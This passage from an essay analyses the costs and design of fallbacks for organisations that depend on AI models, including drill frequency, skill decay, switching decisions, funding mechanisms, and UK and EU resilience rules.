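Either model is easily worth keeping if the insurer has no other fallback. But if it already has the older model, adding the rival's would cost $48,000 and provide only $45,000 of extra protection, and reserving capacity would make it a clear loss. Adding the rival's model would be worthwhile if the insurer expected its supplier to withdraw every model at once, or if each day of failure cost it twice as much.

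The table probably overstates the benefit of preparing for a withdrawal, because an insurer with no second model would set one up rather than sit idle for all 18 days. If that took a week, preparing in advance would save only that week. Short outages end before a second model can be set up, so they are the better reason to have another supplier ready, even though each outage costs far less than a withdrawal.

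The clerks fail the test if every letter matters equally. But if they read the most urgent fifth first, and those letters account for half of the losses, they prevent $127,500 in losses a year, more than twice what they cost. They would also still be working if all the insurer's models failed.

### A fallback that nobody had to fund

Opus 4.8 partly shows that a fallback can be worth its expense even before something fails. In June, Anthropic was selling the model every day and using it to answer some of the questions sent to Fable 5. Customers were paying for it as a product, so it had no separate standing cost for a manager to cut. Daily use also kept it ready, as Amazon's engineers recommend for any fallback a company really needs.

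The timing helped a great deal, because three days after a launch the previous model is close to a hot standby. A year later, customers may have rewritten their prompts to suit the new model, as Kondratiuk's prompts had drifted to suit one model, and may not have checked the old one since. A customer then has to pay for testing that it used to get free. Suppliers also retire old models, and a customer can't keep one online by itself.

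The June shutdown resulted from a legal order and Anthropic's inability to tell who was a foreign national, not from cost. Cost better explains why a large company would have no second supplier ready, since reviews and reserved capacity are expensive. It explains much less about small users such as Kondratiuk, who had put off his test for months even though the repair to his prompt took 20 minutes.

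## How to size, test and practise a fallback

The clerks in the insurer example were worth their cost only because they read the most urgent fifth of the letters first. Deciding in advance which work must continue is usually the cheapest step in designing a fallback, and it determines how large the rest of the fallback has to be.

### Choosing the minimum service

Managers list what a service does, decide which parts must continue during a failure and at what volume, and then work out the staff and equipment they need. The seven terminals at NATS could handle 60 flight plans an hour, or one plan per terminal about every seven minutes. If NATS had set its minimum at 30% of the 800 plans in a busy hour, or 240 plans, it would have needed 28 terminals and enough trained people to use them.

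Todd Thiemann, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, uses the term "minimum viable company" for the services and assets a business must restore before it can operate. He told ITPro that these may now include AI models, prompts and configuration data. An AI agent may also need service accounts, access keys and a working login system.

Some AI uses have no fallback. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, calls a use "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another model in acceptable time, "degradable" if it could continue in a reduced or non-AI form, and "irreducible" if it could do neither. In one of his examples, a firm replaces its fixed rules for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model and then scraps the rules. That firm has to rebuild a fallback or accept that monitoring will stop when the model does.

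A minimum that suits a short failure can be wrong for a long one. Hospital downtime after a major computer failure or cyberattack averages more than four weeks, according to Digital Health Insights' *Would your hospital survive 48 hours without Epic?* (2026). (Epic is a widely used patient-record system.) A hospital can postpone routine appointments for two days, but after four weeks some of those patients will need urgent care, so it needs different minimums for failures lasting a day, a week and a month. Department heads also have reason to describe all their work as essential, so someone senior has to reject some of those claims.

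### Limiting the primary system

An operator can also limit the primary system's load so that the fallback can carry enough of it during a failure. The invented port's clerks can carry 40% of normal traffic. If the port wants at least half of its traffic to continue during a failure, it can never handle more than 80% of normal traffic. This limit is far too expensive to keep permanently. An hour without service costs the port $500,000, so giving up a fifth of its traffic would cost about $100,000 an hour, or $876 million a year, while its failures cost only $2.4 million a year.

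A limit that applies only when trouble begins is far cheaper than a permanent one. Zoox does this when it puts fewer taxis into service because its remote staff are busy, and in the invented taxi queue an early cut would have inconvenienced passengers very little. But the operator has to know how much the fallback can really cover, and be willing to turn customers away while the primary system still seems to be keeping up.

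Limiting an AI system's workload can also slow the decay of its fallback. Shelby describes a firm whose AI assistant answers customers' first questions while a staffed contact centre could still handle all the calls. The firm will be tempted to shrink the centre. If a rule allowed the assistant to take only as many calls as the centre could handle, every dismissal would lower that limit, and managers would see the effect immediately.

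### Giving the fallback daily work

Using a fallback for some of the work every day keeps it exercised and exposes its faults early. For software, Amazon suggests running the main system and the fallback all the time and choosing at random between their answers, so that both are tested. But the operator then pays to run two systems, and customers sometimes get the poorer answer.

The invented insurer could do something similar by having its clerks also read 20 of the 1,000 letters the model reads each day. This would also help it notice if the model kept running but made more mistakes. If the model went from misreading 2% of letters to misreading 10%, the clerks could expect to find ten misread letters in a five-day week instead of two.

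Some regulators set a minimum amount of practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes the American rule for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep an active licence. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Looser arrangements are hard to check. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later government auditors found that the agency had no good way to know how often pilots did so.

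It is much less clear how much practice is enough. In a simulation by Park and colleagues, people with no compulsory practice ended with a skill of 0.159 on a scale from 0 to 1. Doing 10% of tasks without AI raised this to 0.218, 20% to 0.305 and 30% to 0.418, which is still below 0.5, the study's threshold for resilience. These figures depend on assumed rates of learning and forgetting, and the evidence from real doctors is mixed.

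Daily work also doesn't show that the fallback can scale up in an emergency. Clerks who read 2% of the letters have never had to handle all of them, so the insurer still needs an occasional drill at the full emergency load.

### Avoiding shared faults

Using different software or people for the fallback can mean paying twice for development and safety checks, which is why NATS did not do it for flight plans.

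There are cheaper partial versions. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, groups its data centres into zones with separate power and networks, and avoids updating the software in several zones at once. If an update contains a fault, the other zones are still running the previous version. This wouldn't have saved Ariane 5, because the error was in its software from the start. Shelby suggests the firm with the payment model could keep fixed rules as a fallback. Someone would have to update those rules as criminals changed their methods, or the rules would soon miss most of what the model catches.

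In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners advise industrial plants to train staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. This is simple and costs little, but it only works for things that staff can sense or measure in another way.

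Two systems that look different can still depend on the same thing. Gan and Gan point out that a human reviewer and a second AI model may rely on the same incorrect reference material. A company may reach both of its AI suppliers through the same login system.

### Deciding when to switch, and who decides

Staff know they need the fallback when software stops, but a model that is still running and giving wrong answers is much harder to notice. Shelby gives the example of a credit model at a firm that begins lending to a new kind of customer. The model scores every application on time and the monitors show no fault, but its decisions get steadily worse. He recommends testing such models against cases with known answers and deciding beforehand how many errors count as a failure.

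The right threshold for switching depends on how good the fallback is. Suppose the invented port's software may be sending containers to the wrong places. Working by hand would lose 60% of traffic, costing $300,000 an hour. If faulty software would do $1.5 million of damage an hour, the manager should switch once the chance of a fault passes 20%, ignoring the activation cost. If the clerks could carry 80% of traffic, switching would cost only $100,000 an hour and the threshold would fall to about 7%. An operator with a small fallback is therefore right to wait longer before switching, and will suffer more damage in the meantime.

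Someone also needs the authority to switch to the fallback. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) warns that the person best able to help may be busy elsewhere when time is short, so a plan that names one manager should name deputies too. CISA advises plants to agree with suppliers on when AI features can be disabled, and to give the plant's operator control over this. For physical equipment run by an AI agent, *The Law of Stop* (2026) would require a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use to start a safe stop, without a password or technical knowledge. Such a control is useful only where stopping is safe, and letting more people use it means more needless stops. Railways limit these by making it an offence to use the emergency system without reasonable cause.

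For some tasks no person is fast enough. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, set out four ways to divide control of infrastructure:

- The AI acts alone within fixed safety limits.
- The AI acts while a person watches and can override it.
- The AI needs a person's approval before it acts.
- People set the goals and limits, as in a crisis.

They reserve the first for routine work and jobs such as balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds. For jobs that fast, the trigger has to be automatic too and the fallback has to be a simpler control system, because a person would respond far too late.

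### Returning in steps

NATS's engineers kept restarting the flight plan software before they had found the plan that made it fail, and it failed again each time. A safer return to the primary system begins with finding the cause of the failure. The operator then runs the primary system alongside the fallback without acting on the primary's output, compares the two, and moves the work back in stages. The fallback's staff stay until the last stage is complete.

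Returning slowly means running at reduced capacity for longer. If the invented port spends 12 hours on the handover and averages 70% of normal traffic, it loses $1.8 million. A second 24-hour failure, with the clerks handling 40% of normal traffic, would cost $7.2 million. The slow return is worth it if it cuts the chance of a second failure by at least 25 percentage points. A reduction that large is plausible when nobody knows why the software failed, but much less so when engineers have found and fixed the fault. A comparison over a few hours can also miss a rare fault like the one at NATS.

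### Hidden faults in a system that stands idle

A flat battery, an expired password or a change in the format of a supplier's data can break an idle fallback without anyone noticing.

Suppose faults appear at random at a rate of r a year, and every test finds and repairs them all. At time t after a test, the chance that the fallback still works is e^(−rt). The primary system could fail at any moment between tests, so the operator needs the average over the whole interval T. The average chance that the fallback is broken when called on is

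1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

If the fallback develops one fault every five years on average, r is 0.2. Testing it every year then leaves a 9% chance that it is broken, and testing it every five years leaves a 37% chance. For short intervals between tests, this chance is close to rT/2, so testing twice as often roughly halves it.

More tests also cost more. If the port's clerks always succeeded, they would prevent $960,000 in losses in an average year. Suppose each drill costs $50,000:

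| Time between drills | Chance the fallback is broken | Drills per year | Losses from hidden faults per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5% | $200,000 | $23,600 | $223,600 |
| 9 months | 7.1% | $66,700 | $68,500 | $135,200 |
| 1 year | 9.4% | $50,000 | $89,900 | $139,900 |
| 5 years | 36.8% | $10,000 | $353,200 | $363,200 |

A drill about every nine months is cheapest, though a yearly one is nearly as good. The port's original quarterly drills were too frequent just for finding hidden faults, and would make sense only if the clerks' skills faded quickly.

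The formula assumes that a test finds every fault, which is optimistic. Suppose a fifth of the faults appear only under the full load of a real emergency. Yearly tests find the other four-fifths, but the hidden faults build up from the day the fallback enters service. After ten years the chance that the whole arrangement works is about 62%, instead of the 91% the formula gives. Daily tests of the same kind would raise it only to 67%. An operator in this position should make its tests more realistic before making them more frequent.

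### How much skill to keep in reserve

People differ from batteries because their skills fade gradually, and a drill restores some skill as well as measuring it. Gan and Gan study reviewers who must find errors when an automated checker is unavailable. If reviewers lose 10% of their ability each month and new training takes four months to help, they need to start a failure with

1 / 0.9³ = 1.37

times the ability that the job requires. Otherwise they will fall below the requirement before the training takes effect. The reserve can be smaller if reviewing by hand during the failure keeps them in practice.

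A better checker can leave an organisation less prepared for the checker's failure. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the best checker caught 99.3% of errors while the checker worked. It had no reason to keep its staff in practice, so it caught only 21.5% when the checker first failed. The organisation with the weakest checker kept practising and caught 75.0%. Both organisations minimised their total costs, including all the harm from missed errors. Requiring the first organisation to be able to catch at least half of all errors during a failure would have raised its costs by about 15%. These figures come from a model, but they illustrate Bainbridge's point that the most reliable automation can need the most training for its human operators.

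An organisation can measure its reviewers' ability by planting known errors among good work and taking the checker away. A reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error, so the score has to count false alarms as well:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of good work wrongly flagged)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.05) is −1.645. Reviewers who catch half of the errors and wrongly flag 5% of good work score 1.645. Those who catch 90% with the same false-alarm rate score 2.926. With 100 bad cases and 100 good ones, the standard error is about 0.25, which is small enough to distinguish these two levels of skill but not to detect a small loss of skill between tests.

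The score also suggests a way to strengthen a weak fallback without extra training. If the first group of reviewers accepted false alarms on 20% of good work, they would catch 79% of errors. The organisation would have to delay or recheck much more good work, but that is often tolerable for a day.

### Amazon's objection

Amazon's engineers doubt that fallbacks are worth having in large software systems, although the design methods described so far rest on the assumption that they are. Besides the outage of 2001, the engineers give a smaller example, in which a program is refused memory and switches to a method that uses slower disk storage. The request probably failed because the whole machine was short of memory, and other programs may be turning to the same disk. Such code is hard to test because just making the first request fail does not recreate those conditions.

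Amazon makes the main path more reliable, lets the program that made a request try again, and sends out data before anyone needs it. For example, its servers receive login credentials that stay valid for many hours, so they keep working if the system that distributes new ones breaks down. The four hours of flight data at NATS gave controllers time in much the same way.

The argument is convincing for software calls within one company, which controls both ends of the connection. Many of these failures also end within seconds, so trying again often works. But Amazon published the article in 2019, before many companies were renting language models from outside suppliers, and it doesn't carry over well to three kinds of failure:

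- When a supplier closes or loses its data centre, the customer cannot repair the supplier's system.
- When a government orders a model offline, as in June 2026, the model's reliability makes no difference.
- When a model is running but wrong, trying again may bring another wrong answer, and a second copy will have the same fault.

Each of these can last for days or longer, but Amazon's warning about untested fallbacks still applies. Kondratiuk found this when his replacement model returned old data without raising an error.

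### Seventy-two hours without AI

Some people who work on AI safety have proposed that chemical plants should have to prove they could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and at short notice. In most plants that use AI, it advises operators or adjusts settings on top of the ordinary controls. Separate safety systems that don't depend on the AI shut the plant down within seconds if pressure or temperature gets too high. The proposed test is therefore about whether staff could keep the plant running without AI.

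Under the proposal, a plant would list the conditions for switching the AI off, such as corrupted sensor data, unstable control or an operator's sense that something is wrong. Console operators could declare an emergency without waiting for AI specialists, and shift supervisors would decide how long the AI stayed off. Afterwards, the AI would only make suggestions, which staff would compare with their own decisions while they ran the plant.

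The plant would report three measures: how long staff took to reach safe manual control, how many errors they made without AI, and what share had taken part in a drill. A target might be stable manual operation within 30 minutes. The proposal gives the example of an imagined exercise on a distillation column, in which staff expect to need 15 to 30 minutes and find they may need much longer. No plant has supplied figures to support this example.

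The costs and benefits of one more drill probably vary a great deal between sectors. A hypothetical plant shows how to weigh them. It earns $50,000 an hour, 3% of which comes from AI, and it loses its AI for 72 hours once every five years. If the crew can't run the plant without AI, the plant shuts down for all 72 hours and loses $3.6 million.

| Invented yearly drill | Cost | Readiness | Losses prevented per year, compared with no drill |
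|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0.6 | none |
| 8 hours | $22,000 | 0.8 | $144,000 |
| 72 hours | $148,000 | 0.9 | $216,000 |

The 72-hour drill pays for itself, but the 64 hours it adds to the 8-hour drill cost $126,000 and prevent only $72,000 in losses. This plant should run the 8-hour drill every year and the 72-hour drill less often. It still needs the longer drill occasionally, because the 8-hour drill covers only one shift and doesn't test whether tired crews can hand over to each other. The calculation may be quite different in a hospital, where practising without AI can mean poorer care for patients.

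### Drills in practice

The most detailed published results of a planned day without AI come from office work. In *AI Play/Pause Days*, the software company Atlassian describes an experiment it ran with about 120 people, who used AI as much as possible one day and avoided it another. On the day without AI, over 80% felt an urge to ask it something, and nearly a quarter turned to it without thinking. Afterwards, 92% felt more confident about when not to use it.

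These are participants' own reports, published by a company that sells AI tools. They show how quickly a habit forms, but not how much work people completed without AI. The instructions also allow people to use AI if avoiding it would block necessary work. That is sensible for an office exercise, but a test of a fallback would need to include those tasks.

Organisations in more critical sectors have mostly held tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined failure. Holland & Knight's *AI Interrupted* (2026) announced one for 2 April 2026 to find out where businesses depend on AI and where their controls are weak. The firm announced another session for 24 June. In July, a two-day virtual exercise examined how American healthcare would respond to a widespread disruption. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Operation Vital Signs National Cybersecurity Exercise Summary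 Recap* (2026) calls it the first national tabletop exercise designed for the sector, but it dealt with cyberattacks in general rather than the loss of AI.

Talking through a failure can show that two departments are counting on the same spare staff, or that nobody knows who is allowed to switch a system off, but it can't measure coverage or readiness. No hospital, bank or plant appears to have published how much of its normal work it completed in a drill with its AI switched off.

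Operators could get some of these figures without a drill, because AI services already fail fairly often. If the invented insurer has twelve short outages a year, it could record how many letters its clerks read in each one, how many they misread and how long they took to start. This would measure its fallback under real conditions at almost no cost, though the insurer would learn little from it about a failure that lasts for weeks.

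## Who pays for a fallback and what the law requires

An operator can size and test a fallback correctly and still decide not to pay for it. The invented port spends $640,000 a year on its clerks, which is more than they save the port when others bear half of the loss. The port would keep the clerks voluntarily only if it bore at least 74% of the loss.

### Why competition removes fallbacks

If the port moves a million containers a year, the clerks add 64 cents to the cost of each one. A rival without clerks can charge 64 cents less. Some shippers would pay extra for reliability if they could see it, but nobody outside the port can tell whether its clerks have kept up their skills. The shops that would run out of stock if the port stopped working don't choose the port.

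Each port may also plan to send its ships to the other during a failure. This plan costs nothing on an ordinary day, but it works only if the other port has room, and neither port earns anything by keeping room free. It fails completely if both ports run the same software.

Competition can reward reliability as well, because customers leave a service that keeps breaking down. But customers learn little about a port's reliability if it fails only once in five years. The reward also shrinks when rivals rent from the same supplier, because they all go down together when the supplier fails, and none loses customers to the others.

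### When one weak link holds back everything else

The loss outside the operator can be much larger than half. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat the economy as a set of essential tasks, each done by people or machines. Automation switches a task from people to machines. The key parameter is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, no substitution is possible, while at one or above, no single task is essential. They use 0.3, based on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines.

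Even extreme automation therefore brings limited gains. With σ at 0.3, if AI did a third of the economy's work with infinite productivity and nothing else changed, output would rise by only 18%, because the other two-thirds would limit it. Jones and Tonetti cite computers as evidence. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of American business income paid to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%.

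A failure has the opposite effect. In the model, output rises by less than 1% if tasks worth 1% of the economy become ten times as productive, but falls by 68% "on impact", before people and machines can move to the tasks that failed, if those tasks become a tenth as productive (Neely 2026, *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*).

The production function shows where this asymmetry comes from. Suppose some tasks account for a share s of total cost, and their productivity changes by a factor g while everyone stays in the same job. Output, compared with normal, is then

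(1 − s + s × g^(−(1−σ)/σ))^(−σ/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.3, the first exponent is −7/3 and the second is −3/7. If g is 10, the term g^(−7/3) is almost zero, so the improvement can do no more than remove 1% from the sum in the brackets. If g is 0.1, the same term is 215, and the 1% becomes 215%. The size of the fall depends heavily on σ:

| Elasticity σ | Output if 1% of tasks become ten times as productive | Output if they become a tenth as productive |
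|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.3% | −68% |
| 0.3 | +0.4% | −39% |
| 0.5 | +0.9% | −8% |
| 0.75 | +1.6% | −3% |

Neely's 68% therefore matches an elasticity of 0.2, not the 0.3 in Jones and Tonetti's March 2026 draft. They marked that draft's numbers as preliminary and issued a newer version on 23 November 2026.

The same formula suggests that even a small fallback can prevent much of the loss in output. With σ at 0.3, keeping the failed tasks at 20% of normal instead of 10% reduces the fall in output from 39% to 14%, and keeping them at 40% reduces it to 3%. The cost test for the port assumed that every extra percentage point of coverage was worth the same, but if Jones and Tonetti are right about how tasks combine, the first few points are worth far more than the last.

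If all workers and machines could move freely to wherever they were needed, the 39% fall would shrink to about 5%. Moving them takes time, so a fallback is valuable partly because it is already in place.

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts of any outage. Jones and Tonetti built the model to study growth over decades. It leaves out stocks of goods, which can carry a shop through a day without deliveries, and work that people can catch up on afterwards. How much weak links limit growth is also in dispute. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest case Jones and Tonetti consider, partly because Bayesian Investor doubts that weak links will hold growth back so much. But weak links could matter more in an outage than they do for growth, because an economy that can find a way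 around a missing task in ten years may not find one within hours.

Jones (2026) similarly concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks. Weak links also widen the gap between private and social loss. The firms that perform the 1% of tasks earn about 1% of the economy's income, but their failure could cost everyone else many times that.

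### Four ways to pay

**Public funding** suits a fallback whose users are scattered and don't pay the operator. The British government is paying for eLoran because no shipping line or telephone company would build a national transmitter network alone. But public funding can end with any budget, as Loran-C's did when one president's budget left it out.

**Standing payments** go to a fallback's private owner for keeping it available. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 American states and Washington, D.C., buys generating capacity this way. Owners of power stations bid in an auction for a fixed payment per megawatt per day in a future year, on top of what they earn from selling electricity. For the year from June 2022, PJM bought about 144,000 MW for $3.9 billion. The price in most of the region was $50 per megawatt per day, or about $9 million over the year for a 500 MW plant.

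The usual objection to such payments is that the capacity they buy can be unavailable when it is needed, as much of PJM's was in December 2022. During a severe winter storm, plants totaling more than 45,000 MW, nearly a quarter of the region's generating capacity, broke down or couldn't get fuel. Most of them burned gas. PJM avoided cutting customers off, but it had to use emergency measures and ask the public to save electricity. It charged the owners of failed plants about $1.8 billion in penalties, which a settlement later cut by almost a third.

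PJM had rated each plant largely on its average record of breakdowns, as if the plants failed independently. The cold caused many plants to fail at once, a common-cause failure, and PJM has since changed its ratings to account for this. A company that pays an AI supplier to reserve computers faces a similar risk, because other customers are likely to need theirs at the same time.

**Liability** makes the operator pay for more of the loss and lets it choose the remedy, which is useful because the operator usually knows the cheapest one. But what an operator pays can fall far short of the loss. NATS's penalty was less than 3% of what its failure cost airlines. An operator also can't pay more than it owns, so a firm that could lose everything in a large failure has no reason to guard against losses greater than its assets.

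**A duty on all competitors to keep a fallback** removes the 64-cent advantage of the port that has no clerks, but a port in another country keeps its advantage. The regulator also has to check whether each fallback works.

The details of these methods matter more than the choice between them. The next table applies them to the port, which bears half the loss unless otherwise noted. It shows how much the port gains or loses each year compared with having no fallback. "Practised" clerks have a readiness of 0.9 and "unpractised" clerks 0.5, and they pass a full test at the same rates.

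| Arrangement | Practised clerks | Unpractised clerks | Port's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −$208,000 | −$200,000 | Close it |
| Flat payment of $210,000 a year | +$2,000 | +$10,000 | Let skills fade |
| $240,000 for each yearly test passed | +$8,000 | −$80,000 | Practise |
| Liability for 75% of the loss | +$8,000 | −$80,000 | Practise |
| Duty to have a fallback, never tested | −$208,000 | −$200,000 | Let skills fade |
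| Duty, with a $100,000 fine for failing a yearly test | −$218,000 | −$250,000 | Practise |

A flat payment leaves the port with clerks who are half as useful as they could be, and so does a legal duty to keep clerks without testing them. Paying the port for passed tests has the same effect on it as increasing its liability, but payment comes every year instead of after a disaster.

### What European and British rules demand

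UK financial rules come closest to requiring a specific outcome. A bank or insurer must identify its important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption that customers and markets could tolerate. The Financial Conduct Authority requires the firm to be able to "remain within its impact tolerance for each important business service" in a "severe but plausible" disruption. Shelby notes that this duty took full effect during 2025 and covers any AI that such a service depends on.

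The rule therefore requires an ability that works, not just a plan. It doesn't require a fallback, because a firm that can repair its primary system within the tolerance complies without one. Firms also set their own tolerances and may test on paper or on live systems. A firm that sets a generous tolerance and tests on paper could comply by relying on clerks who have never read a full day's letters.

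The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Article 11 requires firms to test their continuity plans "at least yearly". Article 12 requires all but the smallest to "maintain redundant ICT capacities", meaning spare information and communication technology. Article 28 requires firms to have plans for leaving suppliers that support important functions, and these plans must be "sufficiently tested and reviewed periodically".

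This requires working equipment and tests, not just a plan. But a second server running the same software, like the one at NATS, would count as redundant capacity, and DORA has no general requirement that the backup work differently. An exit plan is mainly for leaving a supplier in good order, but customers of Claude Fable 5 had no notice.

The EU AI Act is weaker on this point. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, and to interrupt it so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". This fail-safe leaves the service stopped. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, and lets developers achieve this through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". A backup is therefore optional, and a developer who chooses to provide one might need only a plan.

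These articles don't apply yet. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must offer at least "the right to obtain human intervention".

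Offering human review requires staff, not just a plan, but it doesn't require many. If one applicant in a hundred asks for a review, the organisation needs enough staff for 1% of its cases. Those staff could handle only a small share of the work if the software failed. Where a law authorises the automated decisions, that law sets the safeguards, so those in a European version of Robodebt would have depended on its own legislation.

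### Shelby's test for a real fallback

In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby argues that these rules come from two traditions with little contact. The AI Act addresses whether a system is safe, fair and well documented, while the financial rules address whether a service survives the loss of the system. A firm can fully comply with the AI Act and still depend on one outside model it cannot replace. Different departments usually handle the two sets of rules and seldom share a list of the AI systems they oversee.

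His remedy is to classify each use of AI by how critical it is and how easily the firm could replace it or manage without it:

| Tier | Use of AI | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical, with no fallback | Tell the board, seek assurances from the supplier, plan an exit and try to make the AI replaceable |
| 2 | Critical, but another model or a reduced service could take over | Set a tolerance for running without the AI, and rehearse |
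| 3 | Not critical, with no fallback | Contain it, and check that it doesn't become critical |
| 4 | Not critical and easy to replace | Monitor it as usual |

The tier depends on the state of the fallback as much as on the AI. Shelby's customer service assistant is in tier 2, but it would move towards tier 1 if managers cut the contact centre's staff, even if the software stayed the same. His payment-monitoring model is in tier 1 once the firm has scrapped its old fixed rules. In a third example, one supplier provides the assistant, several office tools and the document checks for new customers. The firm might tolerate losing any one of these, but it would lose them all at once, so Shelby assesses the supplier as a whole.

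His central claim is that a fallback "documented but not resourced is not a control". Human oversight counts only if the firm has staff for it who can do the work without AI and who practise often enough to keep that ability. Shelby calls any other fallback "fictional" and wants a firm that discovers one to treat it as a serious finding. None of the European and British rules applies this test as directly, though a supervisor could do so under the UK rule just by asking for the fallback's budget, the names of its staff, and the share of normal work they completed in the last test.

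Shelby admits several limits. The matrix relies on judgement, and he suggests that a later version could score the time and effort needed for a replacement. One firm can't see how many others depend on the same supplier. Gradual errors are much harder to check for when a supplier owns the model and can change it without notice. He developed the framework for Britain and the EU, and his examples are invented, so they don't show that firms using it would have fewer or shorter failures. The framework also doesn't settle who should pay. A firm may correctly put a use in tier 1 and decide to leave it there because most of the loss would fall on others.

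### Dependence on a few AI suppliers

Financial supervisors have warned about this dependence since at least April 2025, when the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee named concentration among suppliers of models and computing as a possible risk to the whole financial system. Shelby reports that the Financial Stability Board, an international body, reached similar conclusions. In January 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority began a long-term review of AI in retail finance that raised the same concern. In May 2026 the Authority, the Bank and the Treasury issued a joint statement telling firms to strengthen their oversight of suppliers and their ability to recover. The statement was mainly about cyberattacks using AI and introduced no new rules.

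Stronger powers already exist. The UK Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure would threaten financial stability, and regulators then supervise it directly. Shelby says commentators expect the designated suppliers to include large AI and cloud companies. DORA gives EU authorities a similar power, and in November 2025 they named 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

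Direct supervision could reveal shared data centres and show whether many firms rely on the same second supplier. Suppose ten equally large insurers use AI, six from one supplier and four from another, and each insurer's fallback is the other supplier. If the first supplier fails, the second needs two and a half times its usual capacity to serve all ten. Each insurer could pass its own fallback test when demand is low, yet most could still fail together in an outage. But designation would not have prevented the June 2026 withdrawal, because a government ordered it.

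### When a mandated fallback costs more than it saves

A duty to keep a fallback can be right for one operator and wasteful for another. Suppose ten ports have the same costs as the invented one, and a software failure at any of them causes the same total loss to the port and others. At four of them the software fails once in five years, and a manual fallback at each saves $224,000 a year more than it costs. At the other six it fails once in twenty years, and a fallback at each costs $394,000 a year more than it saves. Requiring all ten to keep a fallback would cost nearly $1.5 million a year more than it saved.

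A rule can also force operators to adopt the wrong remedy. For example, it could make NATS hire more typists instead of improving its software, or make hospital staff practise working without AI where this would harm more patients than it protects. Fixed costs such as supplier reviews are hardest on small firms, so a strict duty could leave only large ones in the market.

The case against a general duty is weaker when a failure spreads beyond the operator. If each port's failure cost the wider economy four times as much as the example assumes, keeping clerks would be worthwhile even at the six reliable ports, with a net benefit of $254,000 a year at each. A regulator therefore needs to know how much other people would lose before deciding which operators the duty should cover. For those operators, it would usually do better to set the minimum service that must continue and check it with a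 test at full load than to specify whether clerks, older software or a second supplier should provide it.
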